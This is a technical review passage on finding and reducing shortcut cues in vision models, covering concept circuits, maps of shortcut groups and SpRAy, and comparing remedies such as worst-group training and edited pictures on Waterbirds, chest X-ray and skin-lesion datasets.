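In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for shortcuts in the connections between concepts in vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and process them through a series of layers. For each transformer, they train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of each layer's computation using only a few active concepts at a time. The transcoder's weights show how strongly each concept feeds later ones. They multiply the strength of each connection by how often its two concepts are active together, and call the resulting map a global concept circuit.

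The researchers tested these circuits by switching off the ten concepts most strongly connected to each of 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% in CLIP and from 70% to 44% in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Switching off random concepts changed accuracy much less, so the circuits capture something the models depend on.

To find shortcuts, the program looks for concepts that are strongly connected to a class but seldom active in pictures of it. In the ImageNet classifier, it picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Other researchers had already found both shortcuts by different means, which is encouraging, but two examples are too few to show how often the rule is right.

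The rule could also miss the most obvious shortcuts. If nearly every wolf picture contains snow, the snow concept is often active on wolf pictures and strongly connected to "wolf". Chen and colleagues classify such concepts as causal. To reduce this risk, they draw pictures of each class from three collections, but that helps only if the collections don't share a bias.

Chen and colleagues also used the transcoder to reduce reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds. They compared the concepts active in pictures with water backgrounds and pictures with land backgrounds, kept those common to both, and switched off the rest. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. Switching off random concepts lowered accuracy on waterbirds over land to 22%. They give no result for landbirds over water, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell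 there. Unlike the search for graffiti and bird feeders, this step required pictures already sorted by background.

### Several shortcuts in one detector

A detector may use different regions in different images, and a map averaged over those images can hide this. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) look for recurring patterns by comparing three models: the detector under examination, a reference model trained for the same task on data in which the suspected cue is roughly balanced, and a model that predicts the cue itself.

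For each picture, the method computes an attribution map for each of the three models, divides the maps into squares and ranks the squares by importance. It then removes from the other two rankings whatever the reference model's ranking can explain. If the detector's and the cue model's rankings still match on some squares, the method counts those squares as evidence of a shortcut. A similar comparison between the detector and the reference model finds evidence for the intended task. Finally, the method sorts the pictures into eight groups by their pattern of evidence and shows typical pictures and error rates for each group.

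Achara and colleagues introduced strong correlations into five datasets and tested two kinds of network on each. One network detected fluid around the lungs, in data where the fluid was correlated with the patient's sex. It drew its evidence for the task from the lungs and its evidence for the shortcut from areas outside them, including around the breast shadow. For a detector of blond hair, the ten pictures most typical of one group showed nine men and eight people with blond hair, and the detector misclassified nine of the ten.

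The researchers checked the maps by covering an eighth of each picture. For a vision transformer on Waterbirds, covering the squares with the most task evidence cut accuracy by 18.5 points, compared with 2.6 for random squares. Covering the shortcut squares raised accuracy by about one point. The results did not always support the maps. For one network on skin lesions, covering random squares cut accuracy more than covering the task squares.

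They also weakened the shortcut regions and strengthened the task regions inside the networks. The table shows, in percentage points, the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups for three of the vision transformers.

| | Original detector | After one change | After five changes | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, by sex | 37 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Waterbirds, by background | 42 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
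| Skin lesions, by source of picture | 38 | 31 | 32 | 14 |

The changes reduced the gaps, but the reference model's gap was smaller in every case. A developer with enough balanced data to train that model could use it as the detector. The maps are therefore more useful for understanding an existing system than for repairing it. They are also less useful for cues that affect the whole image, such as tissue staining or scanner type. Achara and colleagues warn against treating the maps as proof of cause, partly because a square can count as evidence when its importance is unusually low in both models.

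### What works with eight conflict cases

In comparing remedies for scarce data, Delzer and Bender also tested how well SpRAy can find a cue. Four of their five datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the rarest combination of target and cue appeared in only eight training images and two validation images.

SpRAy worked well only for the simplest cue, the brightness of a plain background. With the watermarked faces, it picked out 30 pictures as showing unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six of them did. It produced no usable groups when the cue was gender. Automatic grouping almost always failed, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on plots of the maps. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have repeated their results.

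They compared five remedies, including three discussed earlier: fitting a new last layer, training to reduce the loss on the worst group, and adding edited pictures. The other two use a direction in the network's internal states that corresponds to the cue, similar to the direction a probe gives. One removes that direction from the states, and the other retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with correct group labels for the methods that need them. In the first four rows, both classes have a rare group.

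| Task and cue | Uncorrected | New last layer | Worst-group training | Direction removed | Direction penalised | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright square, background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smile, watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Tumour, hospital colours | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
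| Ovarian follicle stage, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The new last layer helped little on most of the small datasets. It had only 32 balanced pictures to learn from, which the networks had usually memorised already, so almost no error was left to correct. It did best on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training pictures.

The method with edited pictures had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. It changes each picture until the detector switches its label, then a teacher checks whether the correct label has changed too. If the detector switches to "smiling" because the watermark got bolder, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and the method adds the picture to the training set as a new conflict case. In this study, the teacher was another model trained on data without the false correlation. A human expert would have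 had to judge about 4,000 edited pictures for each of the small datasets. In a second version of the tumour test, however, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The researchers had two pictures from each rare group for choosing settings, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Luck therefore had a large effect on which version of a network they kept. When they replaced the correct group labels for the bright squares with SpRAy's nearly identical ones, the penalty method's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.2%.

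### Who decides that a concept is spurious

These methods differ in how much a developer has to know before starting.

| Method | Must someone name the cue first? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps and SpRAy | no | many pictures, some with and some without the cue |
| Probes and ShortKit-ML | yes | a label for the cue on each picture |
| Gradient probes on concepts | no | class labels and enough mistakes |
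| Concept circuits, to find a shortcut | no | pictures in which the cue is often missing |
| Concept circuits, to remove one | yes | pictures sorted by the cue |
| Maps of shortcut groups | yes | balanced data and two extra models |

Methods that don't need a cue named in advance return a group of maps or a set of patches, and a person then has to say what these show and whether the detector should be using it. For chest X-rays, that person probably has to be a radiologist, since few others could tell a sign of disease from a trace of treatment.

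The judgement can be difficult even in ordinary photographs. In about half of Vitry and colleagues' runs on Waterbirds, one suspected concept for "landbird" showed autumn leaves, which are part of the background, but one of its most typical patches was a bird's wing with a camouflage pattern. Removing the concept might therefore also remove some of the evidence for the bird.

The groups may also reveal a cue that nobody was looking for. When Delzer and Bender ran SpRAy on tissue images to find the planted difference in hospital colours, it grouped some images by a black bar that appeared only with healthy tissue in that dataset. They counted this as a failure to find the planted cue, but a developer who didn't know about the colours would have had good reason to investigate the bar.
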